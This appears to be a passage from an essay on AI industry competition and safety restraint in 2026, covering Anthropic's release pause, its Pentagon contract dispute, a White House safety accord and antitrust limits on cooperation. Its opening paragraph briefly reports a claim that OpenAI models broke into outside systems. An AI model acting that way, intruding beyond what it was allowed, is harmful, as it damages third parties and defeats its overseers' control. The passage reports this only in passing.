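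In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Basu also reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay didn't leave it short of money.

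Anthropic went further at the end of November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A long pause could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. But Amodei still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, and a company that stops releasing models can keep training them and using them for its own research. The pause could therefore protect the public from misuse of new models while doing little to slow the race. In early December it was only days old, too recent to show whether rivals would match it or take Anthropic's customers.

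### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of AI tested whether the company would turn down a powerful customer. In July 2025 Anthropic won a department contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were soon running on the department's classified networks. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

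Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions by the department's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Anthropic was earning roughly $14 billion a year at the time, and the contract was worth less than 2 percent of that. The label was a much greater threat to the company, because it could also drive away companies that did business with the military. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

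Replacements were nominally available at once. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied on existing laws and military policy to define those limits. It would also run its models only on its own cloud systems, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved.

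The two companies' terms differed less than the quarrel suggested. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law permitted more. OpenAI's critics objected that its limits might change with the law or the department's policy. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from getting advanced AI, but it may have improved the terms on which a rival supplied it. The dispute drew public attention to OpenAI's contract, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had backed Anthropic's position. The military also didn't have to replace Claude immediately, since the president gave it six months to stop using the model. Some customers rewarded Anthropic, whose app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store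 that weekend.

The customer, rather than rivals, imposed the heaviest penalty in this case, much as a state government did with the soy moratorium. Competition made the threat credible, because the department could punish one supplier only if others would sell to it.

### Restraint by agreement

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered the government to adopt the term the same day (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

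Trump published the text of the accord himself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

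The accord creates no legal duties. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It makes the signatories' checks more alike, but it sets no shared level of danger at which they must all stop and no limit on how fast they may go. Gan's model suggests that safety requirements achieve much less without such a limit. The accord also doesn't cover the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

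An agreement among AI developers to slow down could break competition law, under which agreements between rivals to hold back products are highly suspect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that pressure on prices would lead to careless and dangerous work. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, holding that a defence based on the harm done by competition itself was a matter for Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

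AI developers have more freedom to agree on how to test models or to warn each other about dangers, because neither limits what anyone sells. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed setting up a standards body before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Opinions differ on whether developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate further on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of contributors this question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one of the options was that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the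 lead. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies allowed to delay products together could also use the delay to protect their profits.

A law binding every developer would avoid the problem. In his November essay, Amodei proposes one with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and control of the overall pace. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

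Anthropic's complaint about its rivals is more believable because it supports a law that would bind them too, but the law's content also matters. An Anthropic draft bill leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so many state laws that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.
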